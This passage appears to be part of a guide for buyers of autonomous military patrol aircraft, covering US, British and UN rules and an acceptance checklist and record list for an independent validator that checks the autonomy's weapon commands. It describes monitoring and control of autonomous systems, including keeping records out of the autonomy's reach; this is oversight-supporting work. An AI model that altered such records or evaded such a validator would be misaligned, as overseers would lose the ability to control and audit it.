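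The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could change the validator's rules remotely on its own would probably violate this requirement.

In a letter to the defence secretary about the planned update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened tests or limited commanders' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He was responding to the order for an update and had no new text to assess.

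The Pentagon also plans to rely more on performance in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems it expands. These can show whether a vehicle is useful, but they measure missed detections poorly, because the autonomy may never send an unauthorised command during an exercise for the validator to detect.

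A policy that encourages monitoring doesn't always lead to it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages this. The survey can't show how common the problem is, because it covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

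### Britain and the UN talks

Spayne and colleagues explain that in Britain, equipment authorities defend a safety case, and the Naval Authority certifies that the equipment meets its standards. Officials called duty holders must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, and more serious risks need approval from more senior duty holders. These arrangements make a named person responsible for the risk, but the researchers don't describe any requirement for a separate validator. A supplier should check the current edition of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI.

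Britain may also relax its rules on human judgement. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from around the start of June that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries wouldn't care about keeping a human in the loop. The report describes only a debate, so a supplier shouldn't design for the looser rule yet. If the requirement were dropped, a validator would matter more, because it might be the only check between the choice of a target and the attack.

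The UN talks have added no new requirements so far. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. A News reports that the weapons convention's review conference granted a two-year extension in November, and that when it ends in 2028, the expert group should recommend whether its rules ought to be binding.

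A binding agreement will be hard to reach because the convention works by consensus. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument regulating these weapons, but the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. For now, the conference's decision doesn't require human judgement, monitoring or a separate validator, so a buyer who wants a validator will have to write it into the contract.

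### Acceptance checklist and records

Before accepting the patrol aircraft's validator, the buyer should be able to confirm that:

1. The owner of each rule agrees with the validator's decisions in a set of example cases.
2. The validator gives the right answer for all 128 combinations of the readiness conditions, and for values just above and below each limit.
3. It has passed enough independent trials to support the miss rate that the commander is willing to accept.
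4. The slowest hold in the hardware tests stopped the weapon from becoming ready.
5. Crews doing their normal work still checked alerts properly at the measured false-alarm rate.
6. The weapon stayed safe when testers cut the validator's power, sensors and radio link, one at a time.
7. A named person has accepted the remaining risk for a stated mission, area and software version.
8. The approval lists the events that suspend it, such as a missed violation or an untested update.

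If something goes wrong later, investigators will need to reconstruct both the mission and the decision to approve the system. The buyer should keep:

- the original command, the rule that the validator applied, and the data it used;
- every authorisation and withdrawal, with the time it was sent and the time it reached the aircraft;
- the weapon's measured state before and after the command;
- the alert as the operator saw it, and the operator's response;
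- the versions of the rules and software on the aircraft and at the ground station;
- all test results, including failures, discarded trials and interventions by the safety crew;
- the approval, its conditions, and the edition of each policy it relied on.

Since 8 September 2026, US developers who use AI to write or test the software have also had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and investigators will want to know who approved it.

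The mission autonomy shouldn't be able to alter any of these records. The clocks used to timestamp them also need to agree. If the validator's clock is three seconds behind the weapon controller's, a hold that came two seconds too late will appear in the combined log to have come one second early.
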